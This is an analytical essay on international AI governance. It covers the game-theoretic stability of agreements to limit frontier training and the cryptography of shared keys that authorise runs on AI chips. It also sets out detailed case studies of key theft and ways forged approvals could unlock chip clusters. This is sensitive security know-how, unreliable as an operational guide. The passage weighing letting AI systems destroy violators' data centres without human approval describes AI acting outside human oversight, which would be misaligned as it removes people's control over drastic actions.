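In the last row, a state would be tempted to race even on equal terms, so faster detection would not save the agreement. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise for the value of victory. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might set it between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would set it close to 1. They based the 10 per cent risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent.

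The appendix also contains an algebraic error. Cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), not 1/U(W) as the appendix states. If victory is worth 3, for example, the risk has to exceed 67 per cent, not 33. At a risk of 40 per cent, a state certain to win would expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from defecting, more than the 1 it gets from cooperating.

The model helps explain the preference for verification. Suppose that quick detection limits a defector's chance of winning to 60 per cent under a verification agreement, while a secret way around chip-enforced rules raises it to 90 per cent. If victory is worth 1.5, cheating on the verification agreement never pays, even with no risk of catastrophe, but cheating on the enforced rules pays unless that risk exceeds 26 per cent. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured how far either design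 would limit a defector's lead.

The model assigns a value of 0 to losing to a human rival, just as it does to nuclear war and losing control to AI, and this simplification makes agreements look more stable than they are. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer losing to a human rival over the other two outcomes. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3, the break-even risk in their example would rise from 11.1 to 16.7 per cent.

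The same formula applies to the decision to join an agreement. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would reject an agreement that only preserved the present balance, worth 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions, which in this case would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader by at least 8 per cent.

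### Carrying out the threat

Under Plan A, a country caught cheating would face a much harsher response than a renewed race. American AI chips would run only while China kept sending encrypted "continue" messages, and vice versa. Each country would also place its data centres where the other could destroy them.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* questions whether either government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could either shut down American chips, knowing that its own would be shut down in return, or keep its data centres intact and join the race. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear attack would here stop it from punishing a cheater. A few days' hesitation could be enough for the cheater to win, and the cheater might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism on its own chips.

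Forethought adds that if a third power such as Europe caught up, the United States might have to rely on China to shut down some European data centres, and China and Europe could cheat together. As one remedy, Forethought considers letting highly reliable AI systems destroy a violator's data centres without human approval, but few governments are likely to accept that.

The essay on the deal says Plan A also lacks a procedure for settling disputes before they reach this point. In one part of the scenario, regulators disagree about whether a new Chinese training method is safe, and the two presidents settle it through bargaining and threats. A dangerous AI project, unlike a missile launch that radar can confirm, might be visible only to experts who disagree among themselves. A government could also use the shutdown for other purposes, for example if its economy depended less on AI chips than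 its rival's. One of the plan's creators replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for better procedures.

The plan's own analysis gives about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement will collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

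## Stolen and leaked key shares

A government's signature can also end up on an approval that the government never considered. The calculations above used a 5 per cent chance that each key was in the wrong hands, whatever the cause. But the cause determines how long the damage lasts and whether anyone notices it.

### Four kinds of compromise

A key share, or a complete key on a multisignature list, is compromised if someone other than its rightful holder can use it or if the holder no longer can.

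| What happens | What the attacker gains | When the danger ends | What the state notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the share | Can use it at will, on any computer | When chips stop accepting the old key or the states make old shares useless | Nothing, because its own share still works |
| Someone misuses the signing device | Can sign while the access lasts | When the state cuts off the access | Perhaps an extra entry in the device's records |
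| The government gives the share away | The same as with a copied share | The same as with a copied share | The government knows, but its partners may not |
| Someone destroys the share | Can stop the state from signing | When the state has a working share again | A failure, at the latest when the next request arrives |

The largest recent theft of cryptocurrency was a case of misuse. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. According to Binance's *Security Incident Update*, they gained access to an internal service and submitted withdrawals through it, and the company found no evidence that a private key had leaked. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

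A false approval can occur without a compromised key. Liquid, a Bitcoin-based payment network, requires signatures from 11 of its 15 signers to release bitcoin. In September 2026, an attacker used a software bug to create about 4,000 new tokens on the network, although no signing key was compromised, according to *liquid hack* (Narula, 2026). A bug in a guarantee processor could likewise let a training run start while every key was safe.

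### From one share to three

Under the 3-of-5 rule, an attacker's power grows with the number of shares as follows.

| Shares | If the attacker copies them | If the attacker destroys them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two other states must still approve | Any three of the remaining four can approve |
| 2 | One other state is enough | All three remaining states must approve |
| 3 | The attacker can approve any run | No run can start |

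Because A already has a share of its own, it can license its own company without asking anyone if it steals the shares of C and D. With a 5 per cent chance of obtaining each of the other four shares, A has a 1.4 per cent chance of getting at least two. That is about 12 times the 0.12 per cent calculated earlier for thieves who start with no shares. Under 4-of-5, A's chance falls to 0.05 per cent.

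A thief with three shares of a split key can sign and can also calculate the other two states' shares, because three points determine the whole curve. By contrast, a thief who steals three complete keys from a multisignature list can sign only as those three states.

Destruction is a bigger threat when permissions expire. The backup keys that Petrie recommends reduce it, but each backup is another copy to steal.

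### Why a theft may go unseen

A thief can copy a share and leave the original in place, so a state that checked its safes would find nothing missing. The thief can also wait before using the copy. Humanity Protocol, a digital identity project, lost about $36 million in June 2026 to an attacker who had taken seven private keys from one developer's computer. According to The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine*, the keys had been on the machine since about June 2025, and investigators could not establish how long the attacker had held them.

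Threshold signatures make detection harder because they do not show who took part. THORChain (2026), a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, described how one participant in its signing group obtained the whole of a key that had been split among the group. The participant exploited flaws in the signing software to collect small pieces of the others' shares during 864 failed signing attempts over two and a half days. It then signed alone and took about $10 million. The signature was indistinguishable from a genuine one, so the automatic safeguards did not trigger. The only warning sign was that one participant accounted for far too many of the failed attempts, and nobody was monitoring for that.

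THORChain used an older protocol than FROST, and the attack does not work on Schnorr-type signatures. It still matters for the choice of construction because, in any joint signing protocol, a hostile state is a legitimate participant that exchanges messages with the others' devices, and a software flaw could cause those messages to leak key shares. A multisignature list requires no joint computation between A's and C's devices.

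States could use three methods to detect a forged approval:

| Method | What exposes the forgery | How a thief could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Multisignature list | The approval names a state that did not sign it | Keep the approval inside the data centre |
| Public log of every approval | All states can see the approval | Steal the log keeper's key too, or show different states different logs |
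| Serial numbers from signing devices | A missing or repeated number | Copy the key and prevent anyone from comparing approvals |

A list of names helps only if the named state sees the approval, and a company with a forged approval has no reason to publish it. The chips would therefore have to reject unpublished approvals. The log keeper could put all approvals in a hash tree and sign its root, and a chip would accept an approval only with proof that the tree contained it. Web browsers already use this method to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The states would also have to compare roots regularly to check that they all saw the same log.

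C would immediately recognise a false entry in the log if it used a multisignature list. A threshold signature doesn't show who signed, so the states would first have to ask one another, and a state that had secretly helped sign could lie.

Serial numbers are best at revealing misuse. Suppose C's signing device numbers each approval and has reached 43. If an intruder uses the device to sign number 44, C's next approval will be number 45, and C will find no number 44 in its own files. This works even if the forged approval never leaves the intruder's data centre.

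A thief who has copied the key can put any number on a forged approval, and C's device will show no gap. If the thief chooses 44, C's next genuine approval will have the same number, but only someone who sees both approvals can notice the duplicate. A public log would show both. The most reliable arrangement therefore combines all three methods: separate signatures, numbered by the devices and recorded in a log that the chips require.

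### The Ronin bridge

A public record helps only if someone reads it. Ronin, the network behind the online game Axie Infinity, had a bridge that held cryptocurrency players had moved there from the Ethereum network. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators.

The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators, and the Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, ran a fifth. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked the Axie DAO for permission to sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022). Attackers tricked one Sky Mavis employee, gained access to the company's four validators, and used the old permission to get the fifth signature.

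On 23 March 2022 the attackers withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked currency in two transactions. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a user complained that a withdrawal of 5,000 ether had failed. Ronin admitted that it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. In April the FBI put the loss at $620 million and attributed the theft to Lazarus Group and APT38, which it associates with North Korea, as UPI (2022) reported.

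The signatures identified the validators, and investigators later matched them to the five they suspected. This helped explain the theft, but it didn't help anyone discover it. The equivalent safeguard for the five states would be software in each capital that compares every published approval with that government's own files and raises an alarm within minutes if they don't match.

Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators were slow to keep up with the network, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. Attackers with the same five keys would then have needed three more, but it would have taken only two failed validators to stop withdrawals, instead of five.

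### A hundred shares stolen through one flaw

Ronin's operators blamed the network's small number of validators and set a long-term goal of more than 100, but in November 2026 attackers robbed a network that already had 150 validators.

Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, splits its signing key among its validators, and 100 of them are needed to produce a signature. According to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, it also replaces the key every three days. On 21 November an attacker used stolen key shares to take about $12.6 million from two of its vaults. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the signatures were valid but that the attacker had produced them elsewhere, without a request from the network.

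The attacker had registered as a validator the day before with the minimum deposit. The new account never joined the active group, but it could connect to its members' machines. A flaw in third-party networking software then let the attacker run programs on those machines and extract the key shares, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*.

If each of the 150 shares had an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance of losing 100 or more would be less than 1 in 10^90. This calculation fails because the validators ran the same software, so their risks were not independent. The five states would therefore need different networking software as well as signing devices from different suppliers, even though the networking software never handles a key directly.

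### What thefts from companies show about states

North Korea's record is the best evidence of what a government will do to obtain signatures. The FBI attributes the Binance theft to North Korea (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*) and places it in the same hacking campaign as the Bybit theft. North Korea denies responsibility for the Binance theft.

These cases show that state hackers are patient and study the people around a key. The Binance attackers first infected an engineer's computer in June. The company noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, and in October they got into the signing service. According to Constantin, the operation took five months.

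We cannot estimate from these cases how likely a theft from a government would be. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but nobody has a full count of attempts against companies, let alone against states. Companies also keep many keys online so that they can sign at any hour, whereas a government that approves a few runs a year can keep its key in a vault.

Other differences make states more exposed. A rival government can recruit officials, tap buildings and interfere with equipment before delivery. It can also hire rare experts. THORChain's team needed two advanced cryptographers working around the clock to reproduce the attack, even though it knew exactly where to look and had help from leading AI models.

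Stolen money is also more likely to be noticed than a stolen approval. Customers eventually ask for their deposits, as they did at Ronin, but no customer would complain about a secret training run. States may therefore take longer to discover a theft than the victims in published cases did. However, a forged approval is useful only to someone with a large cluster of chips, whereas a thief can spend stolen currency anywhere. The most likely thieves are governments and companies that already have such a cluster.

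### What a forged approval would unlock

A forged approval works on every chip that trusts the stolen keys and that the thief can physically use. If all AI chips trusted the same five keys, the thief could unlock any cluster in the world whose owner cooperated.

The licence fields described earlier, such as the FLOP ceiling and expiry date, offer little protection against a forger, who chooses their values. Limits that would restrain a forger have to be set in the chip's firmware. For example, the firmware could reject any licence for more than 12 hours of work, regardless of who signed it.

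Even then, the chip must not let licences accumulate. In Petrie's protocol, each valid licence adds to the chip's allowance, and the paper gives no maximum. An intruder who controlled three states' signing devices for an hour and loaded one 12-hour licence a minute could store 30 days of work, enough for the 100,000-chip cluster to perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Capping the allowance at 12 hours would prevent this.

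Licence expiry protects much less against copied keys, since the thief can sign the next licence. The cluster would run until its chips stopped trusting those keys. In the flexHEG designs, the chips stop trusting them at the latest when the firmware expires, provided the thief cannot extend the expiry date.

| What the attacker has | When the cluster stops | Computation by then |
|---|---|---|
| Brief use of three signing devices, with a 12-hour cap | 12 hours after the last licence | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
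| Three copied keys that can approve runs and licences | When the firmware expires, after up to three months | Up to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Three copied keys that can also extend the firmware | Whenever the thief chooses | 10^27 FLOP after 116 days, with no upper limit |

The last row is another reason to use separate keys for runs and firmware. If the same keys served both purposes, a thief with only three of them could keep the old firmware valid on the cluster indefinitely, and the stolen keys would stay valid with it.

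Petrie recommends using a separate key for each batch of chips to limit the damage from a theft, and THORChain's experience supports this. Each of the network's vaults had its own key, so the attacker emptied only one and would have had to repeat the whole attack to rob another.

With batches of 10,000 chips, the keys for one batch would unlock a tenth of the example cluster. In three months those chips could perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold. To run the whole cluster, the thief would need three keys for each of ten batches. But dividing the world's 20.2 million frontier chips this way would take 2,020 batches, so each state would have to look after 2,020 keys.

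A state would be tempted to store all its key shares together, which would defeat the purpose of having several. Humanity Protocol had wallets on two networks, one needing three of six keys and the other three of five, according to QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline*. A developer's computer held three keys for each wallet, so infecting that one computer was enough to take over both.

**Logging.** A log limits how long a thief can work unnoticed. The Ronin theft went undetected for six days, in which time the example cluster could perform 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips required a public log entry to start a run, the states would know about the run before it began. They could send inspectors or pressure the cluster's owner, but the log alone would not stop chips that accepted the copied keys. The second confirmation suggested after the Bybit theft could stop them only if it used different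 keys, stored elsewhere.

Petrie also suggests, as future work, that the security blocks on a chip could sign records of the computations they had allowed. Inspectors could then find work that matched no approval. But every block would need a secret key, which the main design avoids.

### Protecting a share inside a state

Petrie recommends that key holders use certified HSMs and strict physical access controls wherever they store keys. An HSM creates the key internally and can block its export, which makes copying difficult. But anyone who can send it an acceptable command gets a valid signature, even if the request is illegitimate. That was all the Binance attackers needed from the company's signing service.

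The five governments expect a few dozen large runs a year, so each could set its HSM to sign no more than five approvals a month and to keep a permanent record of them. An intruder could then forge a few approvals but not thousands. An insider with permission to change these settings could remove the limit, so changing them should require at least as many people as signing does.

**Subdividing the share.** A state can split its share again by Shamir's method. C's share in the earlier example is 2. C picks a random number, 6, and gives three offices the values of 2 + 6x modulo 17 at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 14 and 3. Any two offices can recover the share. The first and second calculate 2 × 8 − 14 = 2, and the second and third calculate 3 × 14 − 2 × 3 = 36, which equals 2 modulo 17.

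The offices could contribute separately to C's part of a FROST signature instead of reassembling the share for every approval. This would need more software and more messages between offices, and the THORChain case shows that such software can contain flaws.

**Two-person rules.** A simpler precaution is to require two officials to operate the signing device together, each with their own card and code, so that neither can sign alone and each can report the other. The rule works badly if both rely on the same computer network. At Binance, the attackers took control of two wallet developers' systems on the same day. The second official should therefore belong to a different office and check the request on separate equipment.

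Key shares can also lose their separation when one holder lets another sign on its behalf for convenience. The Axie DAO let Sky Mavis do this during a busy period, and the permission was still in place more than three months after it was no longer needed. A ministry might similarly let an understaffed regulator sign for it. Such permissions should expire automatically.

None of these measures stops a government, C, from deliberately giving its share to an ally, A. If the share were later used to forge an approval, C could claim that someone had stolen it, and its partners would find it hard to prove otherwise. The partners could reduce the risk by watching C create its key inside an HSM that cannot export it. C could still sign whatever A asked, but it would have to do so each time, and every signature would use up a serial number that C might later have to explain.

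## Refreshing, replacing and revoking keys

A thief who cannot get three shares at once may still collect them one by one over several years. The states need a way to make stolen shares useless, and a way to recover if a thief already has enough of them. The table separates three operations that are easy to confuse.

| Operation | What changes | What the chips store | When states would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
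| Refresh | The key shares | The same public key | Routinely, perhaps every month |
| Handover | The key shares, the states that hold them and perhaps the threshold | The same public key | When membership changes |
| Replacement | The private key and all its shares | A new public key | After a thief has taken three shares, or when the signature algorithm fails |

### Refreshing the shares

In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) studied an attacker who moves through a network like a virus. The attacker may eventually infect every machine, but only a fraction of them at any one time. Ordinary secret sharing fails against this attacker because a share stolen this year can still be combined with one stolen three years later.

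In *Proactive Secret Sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) solved this by dividing time into periods and giving every holder a new share of the same secret at the start of each. A thief then has to take enough shares to recover the secret within a single period. If a secret must stay protected for five years and its holders refresh their shares weekly, the thief has one week instead of five years.

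To refresh the shares, the states add a random curve that is zero at x = 0 to the original curve. The key is the original curve's height at x = 0, so it stays the same while the shares change. The example key was 11, on the curve 11 + 5x + 3x² modulo 17. If the states add 4x + 2x², the new curve is 11 + 9x + 5x² and the key is still 11.

| State | Old share | Amount added (mod 17) | New share (mod 17) |
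|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| D | 11 | 14 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 2 | 11 |

With the same weights as before, the new shares of A, B and C give

3 × 8 − 3 × 15 + 1 × 15 = −6,

which is 11 modulo 17. A thief who combined A's old share with the new shares of B and C would get

3 × 2 − 3 × 15 + 1 × 15 = −24,

which is 10, the wrong key. Herzberg and colleagues proved that a thief who never has more than two shares from the same period learns nothing about the key, even if the thief robs different states each time.

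The states build the added curve jointly, by the same steps as in distributed key generation, so no single state chooses it. Each state publishes commitments to its own two coefficients. In the small example with base 8 modulo 103, the commitments to 4 and 2 are 79 and 64. B can check its total of 16, because 8^16 and 79² × 64⁴ both equal 13. The check fails if a state adds a nonzero constant term, so it exposes any state that tries to change the key and make the chips reject all later signatures.

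Refreshing shares greatly reduces the risk from slow theft. Suppose each state independently has a 1 per cent chance each month of losing a copy of its share to the same thief. Without refreshes, the thief has a 41 per cent chance of holding at least three shares after five years. With monthly refreshes, the chance that the thief gets at least three shares from the same month in those five years is about 0.06 per cent.

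### What a refresh depends on

Refreshing works only if the thief loses access between refreshes. An intruder who stays inside C's signing device gets each new share as soon as the device calculates it. Herzberg and colleagues assume that operators can expel a detected intruder by restarting the machine. If a machine is under attack during a refresh, they count it as compromised in the periods before and after it.

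The states must also keep the added amounts secret, since a thief with B's old share could otherwise calculate the new one. Herzberg and colleagues therefore have each holder regularly replace the keys that protect its messages. The holder announces its new public key in a message signed with the old private key. If a thief has copied the old key and announces a different replacement, everyone sees two valid but contradictory announcements, which gives the states a rare chance to detect the theft. Instead of using the network, five states could have couriers carry the 20 points, one from each state to each of the others.

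Refreshing does not help if a thief takes many shares at once. Chainflip replaced its whole key every three days but still lost 100 shares through one software flaw.

The 1995 protocol also requires that fewer than half of the holders be compromised in any period. This fits a 3-of-5 rule, under which the key survives the theft of two shares but not three. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the key should survive three thefts, but the protocol does not guarantee a safe refresh when three of the five holders are compromised. States that want to require four signatures would need a later design, such as the one Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues proposed for a dishonest majority in *Brief Announcement* (2016).

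The protocol is also vulnerable to delays, because it assumes that all holders share a clock and receive messages immediately. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a version that works without these assumptions and so withstands some attacks that slow down messages. Timing would matter less for governments that meet once a month to refresh their shares than for computers that refresh theirs every few minutes.

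Official recommendations may not cover any of this. According to *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*, a message on the project's forum, NIST's call for threshold schemes encourages teams to discuss how they would add a way of restoring a compromised participant, but does not require them to include one.

States that choose a multisignature list have no common key to refresh. But each state can split its own key among several offices and refresh those shares without telling the other states or changing anything on the chips.

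### Rebuilding a lost share

The same mathematics can restore a share that a state has lost. Suppose a fire destroys E's signing device and its new share of 11. In the method of Herzberg and colleagues, A, B and C send E their own shares, disguised with a random curve that is zero at E's position, x = 5. Without the disguise, E would learn the whole key.

One such curve is (x − 5)(x + 2), which adds 5, 5 and 7 to the shares of A, B and C. They send E the results, 13, 3 and 5. The weights for calculating the curve's height at x = 5 are 3, −8 and 6, so E gets

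3 × 13 − 8 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 45,

which is 11 modulo 17. E has its share back and has learned nothing about the others'.

Holders can also test their shares regularly, so that a state discovers damage at the next refresh rather than when a company is waiting for a signature. Recovery needs as many intact shares as signing does, so it cannot help under a 5-of-5 rule. The states must also verify that the request comes from E, because an impersonator would receive a working share.

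### Old shares that nobody erased

Herzberg and colleagues write that old shares "should be safely erased". A company can order its staff to erase them, but a state cannot prove to its rivals that it has erased its own. C could copy its share onto paper before the refresh, and inspecting its signing device would not reveal the copy.

Old shares remain dangerous because the old curve gives the same key as the new one. If A, C and D keep their original shares of 2, 2 and 11, they can still calculate the key, 11, and sign with it, no matter how many refreshes have happened. The chips would accept the signature because their public key has not changed.

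Old shares become useless even if some states dishonestly keep theirs. Under the 3-of-5 rule, it is enough for three states to erase their old shares, because at most two then remain. Under 4-of-5, two states are enough.

Current key holders gain no power by keeping old shares, since any three of them can already sign with their new ones. Refreshing protects the states against outside thieves but not against collusion. The protection against thieves weakens if old shares survive in backups, because a thief who finds three from the same month has the key.

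Raising the threshold carries a greater danger. Suppose the states move from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 by issuing new shares of the same key. Any three states that kept their old shares can still authorize a run without a fourth. With a multisignature list, the chip counts the signatures, so the higher threshold takes effect as soon as the chip receives the update.

### Handing the key to other states

*Pivot* (2026) describes how a group can pass its key to another group with a different threshold without ever assembling the key. The design is for another type of shared-key service, but the method works for any key split by Shamir's scheme.

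Suppose the five states want to hand control to three regional organisations, F, G and H, under a 2-of-3 rule. A, B and C multiply their current shares by their usual weights and get 7, 6 and 15 modulo 17, which add up to the key, 11. Each then splits its number among F, G and H using a straight line, because the new threshold is two: 7 + 2x for A, 6 + 5x for B and 15 + 3x for C. F, G and H receive the values of these lines at x = 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each adds up its three values modulo 17, which gives new shares of 4, 14 and 7. F and G together can recover the key, because 2 × 4 − 14 = −6, which equals 11 modulo 17.

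A dishonest member of the old group could change the key by splitting a different number, so *Pivot* requires proof that each number matches the old share it came from. If the new group generated its own key instead, the public key would change and every chip would need an update.

A handover can easily add a state but cannot reliably remove one. Suppose C, D and E hold shares in 2030 and leave the agreement over the next three years. If they kept their 2030 shares, they could jointly approve a training run in 2034 without any current member's consent. This reduces the advantage that threshold signatures have when membership changes. A multisignature list is better for expelling a state, because a chip that no longer lists the state's public key ignores its signature.

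### Replacing a public key

A thief who has three shares from the same period can calculate the key, so issuing new shares of the same key doesn't help. The states have to generate a new key pair and make every chip stop accepting the old one. With a multisignature list, they would have to replace only the stolen keys.

A chip must verify that an order to change keys is genuine. If three signatures were enough, the thief could use the three copied keys to install new ones and lock the states out. The basic flexHEG configuration prevents this by requiring all five signatures for new firmware. The five states can still provide them if the thief only copied keys, but not if the thief destroyed even one.

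The cluster's owner may also refuse to load the update, especially if the owner commissioned the theft. On a guarantee processor, the owner can hold out only until the old firmware expires. Petrie's security blocks have no such mechanism. Their public keys are in read-only memory that is built into the chip's wiring during manufacture. Petrie prefers this to writing the keys in afterwards because it lowers the risk that someone will load the wrong ones, by accident or on purpose. However, it also prevents the states from replacing a public key if the matching private key is stolen.

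Carmakers face a similar problem. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) explains that vehicles stay on the road for 10 to 20 years, and that the security modules in their chips often contain keys and start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture. Limited memory and a fixed number of key slots also make it harder to revoke old keys. Many manufacturers combine a small permanent core with software they can update, accepting that updates give attackers another way in.

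For AI chips, the states could prepare in several ways, which they could also combine.

**Several keys per chip.** A chip could store two public keys, each belonging to a separate 3-of-5 group of signing devices, and either require approval under both keys or accept approval under either. With the earlier 5 and 10 per cent figures, and if the two groups fail independently, requiring both reduces the chance of a false approval from 0.12 per cent to about 0.0001 per cent, but doubles the chance of a blocked one to 1.7 per cent. Accepting either reduces the chance of a blocked approval to 0.007 per cent, but doubles the chance of a false one to 0.23 per cent.

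The factory could build reserve public keys into the chip, with their private keys kept in vaults until the states need them. Switching keys on a schedule is safer than switching by signed order, because an owner who benefits from a stolen key can keep the order from reaching the chip. The version of Petrie's security block that keeps a permanent count of its licences could move to the next key after every 90 daily licences, so a stolen key would be good for at most 90 days of work. Five years would take about 20 keys. This scheme is an inference from Petrie's counter. Its serious drawback is that all 20 private keys must exist before the factory makes the chip, so a thief could steal the last one years before its first use.

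**Updatable key lists.** A guarantee processor can replace a key whenever the required states agree. But it needs a permanent key to check the update, and the states must protect that key above all others.

If nothing else works, inspectors can remove the affected chips, but they first have to find them all, and replacements would take years to arrive.

| Remedy | Effect on a stolen key | Effect on a failed algorithm | Main weakness |
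|---|---|---|---|
| Several keys, all required | The thief needs the others too | Helps if the keys use different algorithms | More keys to lose |
| Reserve keys on a schedule | It stops working at the next change | Helps if the reserves use another algorithm | The states must guard future keys for years |
| Updatable key list | The states can remove it | An update can bring a new algorithm | Whoever controls updates controls the list |
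| Retirement | The chips that accept it disappear | The same | Inspectors must find every chip |

An updatable list is the best choice for a guarantee processor. For security blocks, requiring several keys offers the most protection, because it works without any message reaching the chip.

### When the algorithm fails

An attacker who can calculate a private key from its public key does not need to steal anything, so splitting the key among five states, refreshing the shares and storing them in vaults give no protection. A multisignature list would only force the attacker to repeat the calculation for three keys.

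This danger became more concrete in December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program would not remove them. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

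The companies had told the US government earlier. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity offices confirmed that the discoveries affect some current systems, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day NIST (2026) said it had assessed the recent results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster, starting with the most critical systems. Eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already supported the same advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

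None of these statements identifies a broken algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) inferred one from the NSA's list of methods that organisations should look for in their systems. The list includes common 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one behind Ed25519, but not larger curves or RSA, an older type of signature. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that the attack does not need a quantum computer.

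If this is right, it directly affects the designs for AI chips, because FROST can produce Ed25519 signatures and the main version of Petrie's security block checks elliptic-curve signatures. Valsorda also suggests that the official wording could describe an attack that few organisations can afford. The five states would still be at risk in that case, because their most likely attackers could afford it.

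### Chips that must check signatures for years

The NSA's (2026) advice on firmware applies closely to licensing hardware. It warns that the algorithms that check firmware signatures may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that a poor choice could mean replacing the hardware. It recommends giving priority to the parts that check signatures and leaving enough processing power and memory for future algorithms.

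A guarantee processor could follow this advice, but an update that brings a new algorithm must carry a signature that the chip already accepts. If the chip checks updates with an algorithm that has been broken, an attacker can sign a false update before the real one arrives. The permanent key therefore has to use a post-quantum algorithm from the start.

Licensing hardware is unlikely to be in wide use before the US government's deadlines for quantum-resistant algorithms, so there is little reason to start with any other kind. New equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and the deadline for the whole federal government has moved from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

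Newer algorithms can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. ML-DSA is much stronger, but Otto reports that after publishing separate research on lattices, Anthropic described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-DSA over the long run. Anthropic said its method was not a practical break, and Valsorda considers the result purely theoretical.

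The sensible precaution is to make the chip require two signatures based on different mathematics, for example ML-DSA and a signature built only from hash functions. Valsorda points out that a system is secure only once it no longer accepts any vulnerable key, so a chip that accepted either signature would be only as secure as the weaker algorithm. Requiring both also means that if one algorithm is broken, the chips keep working, because honest states can still produce its signatures, and the other algorithm still prevents forgery.

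Petrie's plan to mix several types of security block on one chip has the same effect. If half of the blocks checked elliptic-curve signatures and half checked ML-DSA signatures, an attacker who broke the elliptic-curve scheme would unlock only half of them, and the computation would still produce wrong results.

The states would also have to agree on who chooses the algorithms. The US government knew about the December weaknesses before the public did, and it still knows details that the companies have not published. In a shared licensing system, a key holder that knew of a secret weakness could forge its partners' signatures, and they might never find out. Rival blocs could each choose one of the two required algorithms, so that a secret weakness known to one side would not be enough to start a run.

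## What key escrow and key ceremonies show

Two cases offer evidence about shared keys that design papers cannot. In 1993 the US government proposed a chip that would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each kept part of the key. The government had abandoned the idea by the end of the decade. Since 2010, volunteers from around the world have helped operate the key that protects the internet's address system, and that arrangement still works.

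### Reading later and permitting now

The 1993 plan was a form of key escrow, in which third parties hold a decryption key, or parts of it, for later authorized access. Escrow lets key holders open something that already exists, such as a recorded call, while authorization lets them permit something that has not happened yet. The same mathematics can split either kind of key, but theft, loss or refusal to use the key has different effects in each case.

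| | Key escrow | Authorization of training runs |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes enough key shares | The thief can read messages, including old recordings | The thief can start new runs but learns nothing about earlier ones |
| The holders lose too many shares | Investigators cannot read messages; users notice nothing | No new run can start |
| Enough holders refuse | One investigation goes without evidence | One project waits |
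| The holders replace stolen keys | Only new messages are safe | Further runs stop, but models already trained remain |

An escrow scheme can require every holder's cooperation because a missing escrow key interrupts nobody's calls. Suppose again that each holder's part of the key has a 5 per cent chance of being in the wrong hands and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable. If two agencies must both cooperate, thieves have a 0.25 per cent chance of holding both parts, and the chance that at least one part is unavailable is 19 per cent. Police could tolerate the delays, but the same rule would delay almost one training run in five.

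### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on ordinary telephones. US officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy many of the new devices. AT&T recalled the original model.

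The government announced the new chip, called Clipper, in April 1993 and made it a voluntary standard in February 1994. It relied mainly on export law to push companies to adopt the chip. A company needed an arms licence to sell strong encryption abroad, but could export products containing the chip much more easily.

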